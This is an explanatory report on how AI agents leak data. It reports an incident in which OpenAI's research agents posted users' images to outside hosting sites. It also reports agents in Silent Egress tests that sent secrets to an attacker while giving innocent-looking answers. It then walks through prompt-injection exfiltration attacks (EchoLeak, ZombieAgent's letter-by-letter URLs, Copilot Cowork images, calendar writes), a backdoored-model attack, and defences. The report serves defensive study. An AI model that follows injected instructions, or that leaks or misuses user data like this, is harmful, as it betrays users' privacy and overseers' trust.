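OpenAI disclosed that its research agents had put ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites. The disclosure appeared on the page where OpenAI tracks its review of its agents' behaviour, as part of a wider admission that the agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* quotes the company's post as saying, "This is not an appropriate use of this data." According to Mills, the leak was the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

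The agents had the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on what users upload, although it excludes data from business accounts unless an administrator opts in. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI removes account details before training, then uses a privacy filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers.

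OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images. According to The Straits Times, it did say they were posted before it tightened security in its research environment in August. So at least three weeks, and possibly much longer, passed between the last upload and the public announcement.

Even the number of images is uncertain. News reports mostly speak of 53 images, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* points out that the 53 cases could be 53 users, each of whom may have uploaded several pictures. The same article describes the links as not publicly accessible, but OpenAI said only that they "weren't publicly listed". People browsing the hosting site wouldn't come across an unlisted image, but anyone with the link can open it.

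OpenAI got the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still working on the rest when it made the announcement. It declined to say whether the images were AI-generated, according to Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told them that anonymised data may still contain personal details. This is likely with images, because a photograph can still show someone's face after the account name is removed.

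OpenAI has not notified the users. It says its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevent it from "reassociating" the images with the people who provided them. According to PetaPixel, OpenAI also declined to say how it had worked out that the images came from users.

If OpenAI's account is right, anonymizing the pictures made the leak less harmful but also harder to repair. A stranger who opens one of the links sees no name attached to the picture. But the person who uploaded it can't learn that it was among the 53, and so can't ask the host to delete it or warn anyone else who appears in it. By contrast, OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties, such as the operators of websites that its agents may have disrupted, because a website's operator is easy to identify.

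European law may not have required more. Any of the pictures that shows a recognisable person may well still be personal data under the GDPR. But the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra information just to work out whose data it holds, and it allows a public announcement instead when notifying people individually would take disproportionate effort. Everyone who had allowed training on their data would then get the same notice, and none of them could tell whether it was about them.

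Nearly everything known about the case comes from OpenAI, including the count, the filtering and the share of images removed. The count may also rise. OpenAI expects its review to take months, and Seetharaman and colleagues report that staff searching its agents' activity logs were still finding previously unknown incidents.

### What does taking material down achieve?

Once a host deletes a file, no new visitor can open it through the link. For an image that was online for an hour at an unlisted address, that may be close to a complete repair. If the host's access logs contain no requests for the file before the deletion, the owner can be fairly confident that no outsider except the host ever held a copy.

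The longer leaked data stays public, the less likely it is that every copy can be removed. A takedown doesn't reach the copies that visitors have saved, and the owner has to ask search engines and web archives separately to remove theirs. Git also keeps earlier versions of a project, so if an agent publishes a file by mistake and then deletes it, the file remains in the project's history. Other people may also have copied the whole project. GitHub advises users whose projects have exposed a credential to revoke it first and clean up the history afterwards.

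How quickly a host acts depends partly on what the material is. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent, and has required them to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A company whose agent published a screenshot of its billing system can't use that law, but it may own the copyright in the screenshot. In that case, US law gives the host a strong incentive to remove it "expeditiously", without specifying a number of hours or days.

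The owner also has to know that the material is online, and the security team at the manufacturer in Glow's report did not. OpenAI could at least search its own agents' logs for uploads. A company that keeps no such logs may have to wait for an outsider to tell it about the leak.

Public attempts to remove information can draw more attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house in an online archive of the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the photograph had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. More than 400,000 people visited the site in the following month. A quiet request to the host carries less of this risk.

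If a confidential document went to one known recipient, the owner can try to get a promise or a court order restricting its use. In American litigation, if a company's lawyers accidentally send the other side a legally privileged document and then notify them, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require the recipients to return, destroy or set aside their copies, and not to use the contents until the court has decided whether the privilege claim is valid. This can restore the company's legal position almost completely by keeping the document out of the trial. But the opposing lawyers still know what was in it, and this may influence which questions they ask next, even if they try not to let it.

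| What leaked | Remedy | Time available | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key in public code | Revoke and replace it, then check the logs | Minutes before the first misuse, but still worthwhile years later | Anything an intruder copied or changed before the key stopped working |
| Email password | Change it and end open sessions | Often days or weeks, with no guaranteed safe period | Messages that somebody has already read |
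| Card or passport number | The issuer replaces it | Until somebody uses it | Money or services already obtained, unless the issuer refunds them |
| Diagnosis, face or fingerprint | Notice to the person, erasure by holders who comply, damages | GDPR notice to the authority within 72 hours of awareness; no deadline recovers the data | Control over who knows it, for life |
| Image or document on a public site | Takedown by the host, then requests to search engines and archives | Until the first visitor saves a copy, which may be minutes or never | Copies already made, and the chance to warn people nobody can identify |
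| Confidential document sent to a known recipient | Request, contract or court order to delete it and not use it | Until the recipient reads it or passes it on | The recipient's knowledge of the contents |

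## What is the lethal trifecta, and does removing one part prevent theft?

The developer in the pull-request scenario lost the SSH key because one agent could read a stranger's comment, open the key file and connect to the internet. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and outbound communication the lethal trifecta, and warns that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has all three. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have supplied, including an email to the user.

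Willison points out that language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary text. But they can't reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's, as Google has acknowledged in a passage Willison quotes, so anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to give it orders. If the agent can also open private files and communicate externally, the attacker has something to steal and a way to receive it, without needing a stolen password or a software bug.

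The three parts make theft possible but not certain. A model can respond differently to the same text, and Willison claims only a "very good chance" that it will follow the attacker's instructions. He lists 17 cases from April 2023 to June 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. But a vendor can only do this for its own product. The Model Context Protocol makes it easy to connect an email tool from one company to a web tool from another, so a user may combine all three parts without any vendor having checked the combination.

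### Why is stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade?

Several companies sell "guardrails", products that try to detect and block malicious instructions. Willison distrusts claims that a guardrail catches 95% of attacks, because he considers that "very much a failing grade" in web security. Attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 14 emails would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^14), and one who sent 100 would have a 99% chance. A spam filter that misses 5% is still useful because each missed advertisement wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time, whereas a missed injection can disclose information that nobody can take back.

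Real attempts aren't independent, because a clumsy attacker may fail every time and a skilled one learns from each failure. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded above 90% of the time against most of them. PIGuard, which held up best against the automated attacks, stopped every fixed attack but let through 71% of the adapted ones.

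Newer models appear to resist attacks much better. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The models were running in Claude Code's auto mode, where automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that the checks would catch a malicious software package if the instructions presented installing it as a routine step in running a project's tests. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The result is encouraging, but it isn't enough to establish that auto mode blocks much more than 95% of attacks, a rate Willison considers inadequate.

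### What happens when the developer removes one part?

The developer could keep private data from the agent by running the agent in a sandbox that doesn't contain the home folder. The agent might still obey the stranger's comment, but it would find no key there to send. It also couldn't log in to the developer's servers, and tests that need a real database password would fail unless the developer supplied a dummy database. The agent's own API key is private data too, as Guan's demonstration showed, so the surrounding software has to keep it where the agent's commands can't read it. This approach suits an open-source project, whose code is public. In a company's private project, the code itself is confidential, and the agent has to read it to review it.

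To remove the untrusted content, the developer would let the agent review only changes from people they trust. The stranger's comment would never reach the agent, but the developer would have to review strangers' pull requests themselves, which is the job they wanted the agent to do. Untrusted text could still get in, because even a trusted colleague's change can include text copied from a website.

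If the developer cuts off network access for the agent's commands instead, the agent can still read the comment, run the command and open the key, but the connection fails. The agent also can't download the software the tests need, so the developer has to install it beforehand. The developer also has to stop the agent from posting its review on GitHub, because it could put the key in the review. The agent can write a draft for the developer to read and post.

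Removing the key or the network access also protects against an attack that involves no prompt injection. The agent runs the tests in the pull request, so the stranger can write a test that steals the key. That test would run no matter how well the model resists malicious instructions.

Willison generally recommends restricting outbound communication, because he thinks this reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, does this by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Malicious text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong.

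### Meta's Rule of Two

An agent without a network connection can still do damage, for example by deleting the project. On October 31, 2025, Meta published a design rule that covers this as well as theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
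- It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts when the agent has an empty context window (the text the model can see). If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

The main difference between Meta's rule and Willison's trifecta is the third property, which in Meta's version also includes changing state, meaning any action that alters something. If the stranger's comment had told the agent to delete the developer's archive, no data would have left, so Willison's trifecta wouldn't cover the attack. Under Meta's rule the agent has all three properties, because it reads a stranger's text, can reach a sensitive system and can change what is there.

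Meta gives three hypothetical agents that follow the rule.

| Agent | Property it gives up | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | Changing state or communicating externally | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent doesn't visit web addresses it has constructed itself |
| Research assistant that browses and fills in forms on any site | Access to sensitive systems or private data | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins |
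| Coding agent that changes a company's production systems | Untrustworthy inputs | Software filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

These agents restrict a property more than they remove it. The travel assistant still makes bookings, so its safety depends on the person who confirms them. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

Willison liked the rule because it covers attacks that his trifecta leaves out. He called it the best practical advice available while no reliable defence against prompt injection exists. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a practitioner's commentary, also welcomed the rule, noting that only months earlier AI companies were saying prompt injection could be fixed.

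Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", but Willison then pointed out that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state can cause harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it can only make changes where they don't matter, such as in a sandbox. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

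Counting properties per session also misses untrusted instructions that an agent has saved in its notes. An agent might read a stranger's web page on Monday and save an instruction from it in memory. On Tuesday it reads only its own notes, so it appears to have no untrustworthy input. To prevent this, the software would have to treat anything an agent writes after reading untrusted content as untrusted too. Even that might not be enough, because models can write prompt injections without an attacker. Willison reports that OpenAI found some of its models in training had done this in the summaries they write when a conversation becomes too long.

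### One tool can supply two parts

Permission settings usually list tools, but a single tool can supply more than one part of the trifecta. A web search brings in text written by strangers and sends the query out, so an agent that can open private files and search the web has all three parts.

In September 2025 the researcher Abi Raghuram demonstrated this on Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents that had just added AI agents. He hid text in a PDF, and when a user asked for a summary, the agent collected the names and revenue figures of the user's clients and put them into a web search for an address the attacker controlled. Willison suggested that Notion could stop its search tool from accepting web addresses. That would close this route to the attacker, but the search company would still receive whatever the agent searched for.

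GitHub's official connector for agents supplied all three parts by itself. It could read public issues (bug reports that anyone can file), read private projects, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

### Can agents that are safe alone combine into all three?

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and divide up a task. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested whether a malicious ticket could exploit this ability.

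He used two agents that come with the product. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He set up an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anybody else's. This user's ticket contained an instruction to copy another ticket's text into this one, with the help of other agents if necessary. When an administrator had the agents process the ticket, the categorising agent recruited the record agent, which made the copy. The ordinary user could then read the confidential text in their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

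The data never left ServiceNow, so blocking internet access would not have stopped the leak. "External" in the trifecta has to mean outside the group of people allowed to see the data, so another employee can count as external. The agents also used valid permissions, because they ran with the administrator's rights, but the administrator had not authorised any copying. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

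The record agent was arguably unsafe even alone, since it could both read tickets written by strangers and change them. But an administrator who wanted a ticket categorised had no reason to expect that an agent with that power would be involved. An organisation that applies the Rule of Two to each agent separately would miss this risk, so it has to count the properties of every agent that the first one can call on.

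The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from the default settings. ServiceNow agreed that the feature worked as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but the feature was still on by default in early 2026, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello thinks customers should have to switch it on. He also recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person supervise any tool that can change records or send email. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but customers can follow both recommendations without it.

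### What if the model itself has a backdoor?

Willison's trifecta assumes that the malicious instruction reaches the model from outside. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack in which an attacker trains the malicious behaviour into the model beforehand. The attacker adds a backdoor to a freely available model and publishes it as a specialist assistant, for example for people who care for a relative with Alzheimer's disease. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that starts only when certain words appear. Back-Reveal uses words that the intended users would naturally type, such as "memory" and "care" in the same question. The model then looks up what the agent has stored about the user, sends it to the attacker's server in a request that resembles a search, and answers the question helpfully.

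Zhang and Pei built this backdoor into three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They tested each configuration on 1,000 questions that contained the trigger words. The models looked up the stored data and then contacted the attacker's server in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases. When the trigger had at least two words, no more than 0.3% of ordinary questions set it off. Scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so someone trying out the model would probably not notice anything wrong.

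The experiment used synthetic user data in a sandbox. Its percentages measure how often a backdoored model attempts the theft once it is installed, not how many people would install one. Zhang and Pei also assume that the agent can read stored personal data and contact any address. They used the results for single questions to estimate how much an attacker could collect over a longer conversation, and they call these estimates an upper bound because real users may stop answering.

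One could count the model itself as untrusted content and keep the trifecta intact. The developer can't remove that part, though, because there is no agent without a model. They can choose a model from a source they trust, or remove one of the other two parts. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a more general condition for theft:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

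The symbol ∧ means "and", so all five conditions must hold for the theft to happen. The agent must have access to a secret (S), something must trigger the malicious behaviour (T), and the agent must have the authority to act (A). There must also be an open route out (E) and an adversary who can receive or decode the data (R). Removing any one of these prevents the theft, so a backdoored model on a computer with no network connection can't send anything to its maker. Matsuoka also warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model has a backdoor.

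### Careless leaks need no untrusted content

Willison's and Matsuoka's conditions both describe theft by an attacker, but agents can also leak data without one. In NordLayer's case, the coding assistant sent production passwords to an outside service without having read anything malicious. The agents in Glow's report published internal screenshots without anyone tricking them into it. An agent that reads only trusted material can satisfy the Rule of Two while having both private data and an open network connection, and it could still leak data in either of these ways. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes.

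A developer who can remove only one part should choose private data or outbound communication, since removing untrusted content doesn't prevent leaks caused by carelessness or a backdoor. Removing private data protects more completely, because an agent can't leak data it never had. Cutting off communication works only if the developer has found every route out, including routes to other people inside the company.

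### Don't useful agents need all three parts?

An email assistant has to read private messages, many of them from strangers, and send replies. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, notes that companies are already deploying agents that often have the whole trifecta. If only agents with all three parts were useful, advice to remove one part would amount to advice not to use agents.

An assistant that needs all three parts over a working day may not need them all for any one task. For example, it can summarise the inbox without being able to send anything, and compare hotels without access to the inbox. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode" for tasks that don't require the user's accounts. Willison, who is generally sceptical of browser agents, called it "very smart".

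Meta's rule allows an agent to change which of the three properties it has during a session. For example, it can research something on the open web and then move on to internal systems, provided the software first disables external communication. The software must keep communication disabled until a new session starts, because any malicious text from the web is still in the context window. Restoring communication earlier would give the agent all three properties at once.

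Some single tasks need all three parts of the trifecta. The assistant in Chen's example, which cancels a sick user's meetings, has to read a private calendar containing other people's entries and then send email. But the software could restrict it to sending one fixed cancellation message to the people invited to that day's meetings. An attacker who had added their own address to a meeting would then learn that the user had cancelled, but would not get the rest of the calendar.

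Willison considers it unfair to leave decisions about these restrictions to ordinary users. Some tasks are also too open-ended to restrict in this way, such as "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed", which OpenAI's head of security gave as an example of a riskier request. For those tasks, Meta relies on human approval, but concedes that it can be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background.

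## How do links and displayed images carry data out?

An agent that can't send email or upload files may still be able to send data by requesting a web page, because the request includes the page's address, and an address can contain almost any text. When someone searches a health website for "knee surgery recovery", the browser usually puts those words in the address of the results page, which is how the website receives them. An attacker's website can receive a password from an agent in the same way.

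OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker can therefore steal data by getting an agent, or the program that displays its answer, to request an address on the attacker's site that contains the data. The page doesn't have to exist, because the server reads the address before replying that there is no such page. Encrypting the connection hides the full address from eavesdroppers but not from the website.

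### Clicks, previews and images

In the simplest version, a hijacked agent puts private data in a link's address, and the data goes to the attacker when the user clicks the link. A careful user might notice the data, but an attacker can hide it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. A phishing email made Copilot look up sensitive information in the user's inbox and add it to a link as invisible characters. The link looked ordinary, but clicking it would have sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

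Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram automatically fetch a linked page to preview its title and a picture. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, points out that this preview sends the same kind of request as a click. If somebody talks to an agent through such an app, data in a link can leave as soon as the agent's message arrives, even if the user never clicks. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed to this leak in its default Telegram setup, although one setting turns the previews off. Willison (2024) had described the same problem in Slack and Discord, and passed on a tip that a program posting to Slack can tell it not to preview links.

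Images can carry data out without the user seeing a link. A web page or email often contains only a picture's address, and the browser or mail program fetches the picture automatically. Many chat interfaces do the same when a model's answer includes an image address written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. If the address points to the attacker's server and contains private data, the interface sends that data to the attacker as it displays the answer, and the user sees at most a broken picture.

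### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending one email. Aim Labs, a security research team, discovered it, and Ravia (2025) gives the team's account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace which defence failed at each step.

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching their email, files and chats, then giving the model whatever looks relevant. An attacker outside the company can't use its Copilot but can email the employee. The search must then pick out that email. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long message with sections on many topics an employee might ask about, such as staff training and leave, and repeating the malicious instructions in each.

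Microsoft had a filter meant to keep prompt injections from reaching the model. Aim Labs got past it by phrasing the instructions in an email as if they were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI. The instructions were to put the most sensitive information available into a web address and not to mention the email, so Copilot didn't list the email as a source.

Copilot also removed external links and images from its answers, but it missed those written in a Markdown format that puts the address separately from the text it belongs to. As a result, the attacker's image address stayed in the answer.

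The last obstacle was the browser, because a web page can give it a content security policy that includes a list of the sites from which it may load images. The attacker's site wasn't on Copilot's list, but many of Microsoft's own services were. One of them, part of the workplace chat program Teams, would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore sent the image request to Teams, which passed the stolen data on by requesting the attacker's address. Aim Labs had already found a similar route through Microsoft's SharePoint, but that one required the employee to accept an invitation from the attacker.

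Aim Labs calls this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything in the answer. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix in May, before either published anything about it. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the overlooked type of link, along with embedded images, from external content.

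A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found a similar way to get data out of the same product. The Hacker News (2026) reports that their attack, SearchLeak, began when a user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft website. The link contained an instruction for Copilot to search the user's data. According to SC Media, a timing flaw then let the browser request an image while Copilot's answer was still arriving, and Microsoft's search engine Bing relayed the request. Microsoft says the flaw is fully mitigated. Varonis demonstrated the attack but did not report anyone using it.

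### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

In EchoLeak the image appeared in Copilot's answer, but an agent that can send messages can also get another program to load an image. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates this with Cowork, an agent that works across a user's Microsoft email, files and chats. Microsoft's documentation said Cowork asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that Cowork didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and that users couldn't change this.

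The exception can allow leaks, though it looks reasonable because the user already has the right to see their own data. Outlook and Teams load external images when the user opens a message, so even a message addressed only to the user can send data to a stranger.

In PromptArmor's test, the user had installed a skill from the internet. Five of the skill file's 81 lines contained a prompt injection. When the user asked for a review of the week, Cowork collected download links for the user's files and put them into the addresses of images in a Teams message. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker's server. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in, so the attacker could obtain entire documents even though the image addresses contained only links.

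The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found more documents than Cowork's automatic choice of model. Five trials of one injection are too few to establish how often such attacks succeed in general, but using a recent model didn't prevent this one. The user would have had trouble noticing the attack because Cowork's activity log didn't show the contents of the message.

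Willison (2026) discussed the findings on May 26. PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors AI products, describes the problem as a design risk rather than a single bug and does not mention a fix by Microsoft. PromptArmor advises companies to limit what each user can access. Administrators can also block file downloads from SharePoint, but employees then can't print or sync the affected files or open them in apps such as Word.

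Requiring approval for messages to oneself would remove the exception, but users would have to see the image addresses to make an informed decision. They would probably approve a request that read only "Send this weekly review to yourself?"

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI had tried to stop leaks through web addresses by forbidding ChatGPT to alter them. ChatGPT could open an address in an email exactly as written but couldn't, for example, add the user's name to the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company, got around this restriction.

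Babo's malicious email supplied a set of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT could spell out private information by opening the right addresses in order, without altering any of them.

Requests can arrive out of order, so Babo also made a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. Spelling out ten letters or digits therefore takes 360 addresses (36 characters × 10 positions), which a program can generate instantly.

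The requests came from OpenAI's servers before the user saw an answer, so the image rules in the user's browser had no effect and the user had no chance to intervene. In another version of the attack, a malicious file changed ChatGPT's memory so that ChatGPT leaked data before each later answer.

Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. In July 2026 Willison described a similar attack that Ayush Paul had carried out on Anthropic's Claude. Claude couldn't open addresses it had made up, only ones that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Paul built a site that told Claude to look up the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer.

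According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. It has since stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

### How often does the visible answer reveal a leak?

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a malicious web page could make an agent send out a secret, and whether the agent's answer showed any sign of it. The researchers, who work at eBay, ran all the tests on their own computers with synthetic data. Their agent used one small model, qwen2.5:7b.

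In each run, the user asked the agent to summarise a page. The software automatically fetched the page and gave its title, description and text to the model. This material contained an instruction to send a secret, such as an API key, to the attacker's server. The researchers tried four places for the instruction, and varied whether the software reached the page directly or through redirects and whether the agent was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, making 480 runs.

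The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. The rate was about 99% when the instruction was to send the whole secret and 77% when it was to send pieces. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless. The agent sent the secret in a tool call, received a reply from the attacker's server and wrote a normal summary of the page. A safety check on only the summary will miss the leak because the secret isn't there. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the stolen data was in the answer, inside the image's address, so a better filter on the answer could have caught it.

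Lan and colleagues also compared defences, testing each in 30 runs. Here "attempted" means the agent tried to send the secret, whether or not a defence stopped it.

| Defence | Attempted | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to treat web content as data | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 57% | 57% |
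| List of permitted sites | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Block on words such as "password" in addresses | 23% | 0% |
| Block on random-looking values in addresses | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The agent tried to leak the secret in every run with the tags and every run with the list of permitted sites. The tags stopped none of these attempts, while the list stopped them all because the attacker's site was clearly not on it.

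The results for the other blocks are harder to interpret. The block on suspicious addresses rejects any address that contains the word "collect" after the site's name, and the paper's sample attack uses that word. The block on random-looking values stopped nothing, because the agent made no attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such values when monitoring is active. But this check happens after the model has written its request, and they don't explain how the model would know about it.

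The figures for split secrets also contain an error. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of those runs, but among the first three requests in 16%. By their own definition, the second figure can't be lower, because the first three requests include the first one.

The experiment also favored the attacker. The secret was already in the text the model read, and the agent had almost no standing instructions, so the 88.1% figure is not an estimate for commercial agents. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only one model. The finding about visible answers is likely to hold more widely, since any agent that can make web requests can put data in a request and leave it out of its answer.

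### A calendar entry can also carry data out

Blocking every external image and web request can still leave a way for data to get out. Miggo Security found one in Google's assistant Gemini, which can read and edit a user's calendar. The Hacker News reports that the attacker sent the user a meeting invitation with an instruction hidden in its description. Gemini followed the instruction when the user later asked an ordinary question about their schedule.

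Gemini summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar entry and gave the user a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new entry. Google has since addressed the flaw.

The attacker could already read part of the calendar, so Gemini didn't have to contact a server belonging to the attacker. The same could happen with a shared document, a customer database or a support ticket, as it did in Costello's test of ServiceNow. A developer looking for ways data could leak therefore has to check who can read each place where the agent can write.

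### How do the defences work, and where do they fail?

The simplest defence against image leaks is to block external images. The interface can show the image's address as plain text or omit it. Users lose pictures from the web, but many workplace assistants can work without them.

Most products compromise by allowing images from a list of trusted sites, and EchoLeak got around such a list through Teams. Willison describes another attack, on the email assistant Superhuman, whose list included a Google site for documents. That site also hosts Google Forms, which stores data that arrives in the address of a request, so an attacker could collect the contents of emails in a form. Superhuman fixed the problem. Salesforce's list included a site whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received data about sales contacts. Salesforce corrected its list and restricted the links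 its agent could produce.

These failures happened because the companies trusted a site without checking everything it could do with a request, or who owned it. The list also controls only what the user's browser loads, so it doesn't affect requests the agent makes from a server, as it did in ZombieAgent.

A product can also **remove or rewrite links** in an answer before the user sees them. Amazon stopped displaying links in its Q for Business assistant in response to a leak, according to *Trust No AI*. This prevents accidental clicks but makes it harder for users to open an answer's sources. Removing only external links is more convenient, but the software has to recognise every way of writing one, which Copilot's did not. Cutting the extra values off the end of an address is not enough either, because the data can be in the name of the page or even the name of the site, which a computer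 has to look up before it can connect.

OpenAI **checks whether an address was already public**. Its January 2026 explanation describes an index of web addresses, built by a program that scans public pages and has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can automatically open an address in the index. An address containing a user's diagnosis is unlikely to be there, because it didn't exist before the attack.

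If the exact address isn't in the index, ChatGPT has to try another site or show the user a warning. In a separate explanation of its defences against prompt injection, OpenAI says the warning can show users what information would be sent out, and that the check also covers its Atlas browser and Deep Research tool.

OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted sites for two reasons. Many legitimate sites have links that immediately forward visitors to another site, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people who see many false alarms may learn to click through them.

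The check has a gap because the choice between public addresses can itself reveal information. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger notes that a large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index. An attacker could assign a letter or digit to each page and repeat the ZombieAgent method. Rehberger says OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper.

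Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in one session, or having it reuse a stored copy of the page. Either would make it harder to spell a word with repeated letters, but an attacker with more pages could assign several to each letter. He still considers the check a significant improvement, provided OpenAI uses it everywhere. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone.

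An agent can leak some secrets without writing them into a link. If an attacker wants to know only whether a user is pregnant, the agent can reveal the answer by opening one of two ordinary public pages, one for yes and one for no.

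## How do network allowlists work, and how have they failed?

An egress allowlist blocks requests to any destination that isn't on it, so it doesn't need to detect whether a request is malicious. It would probably have stopped the command in the stranger's pull request, because the developer had no reason to list the address that receives the SSH key.

A network allowlist is most useful when the model has no reason to be suspicious. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The instruction came from the user, so a filter that looks for prompt injections in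 files or web pages would not have caught it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the network and on readable files could have stopped the theft.

### How the proxy checks a connection

The sandbox blocks programs from connecting to the internet directly, so they must go through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. When one of the agent's commands needs a website, it sends the request to the proxy, which compares the site's name with the allowlist and then opens or refuses the connection. Anthropic runs Claude Code's proxy outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't easily tamper with it.

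The block has to cover every program the agent starts, or a script could connect without going through the proxy. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security rules, uses a firewall rule that rejects any agent traffic that bypasses the proxy. Before each agent starts, the testing software tries to get around the restrictions, for example by connecting to a numeric address instead of a name. It also checks that permitted operations still work.

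Allowlists usually contain host names, such as github.com, because the numeric addresses behind the names change. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on a company's own server clusters, describes rules based on numeric addresses as insufficient. The lists can be long. *Permission Denied* uses a list of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, and adds no domains for particular tasks.

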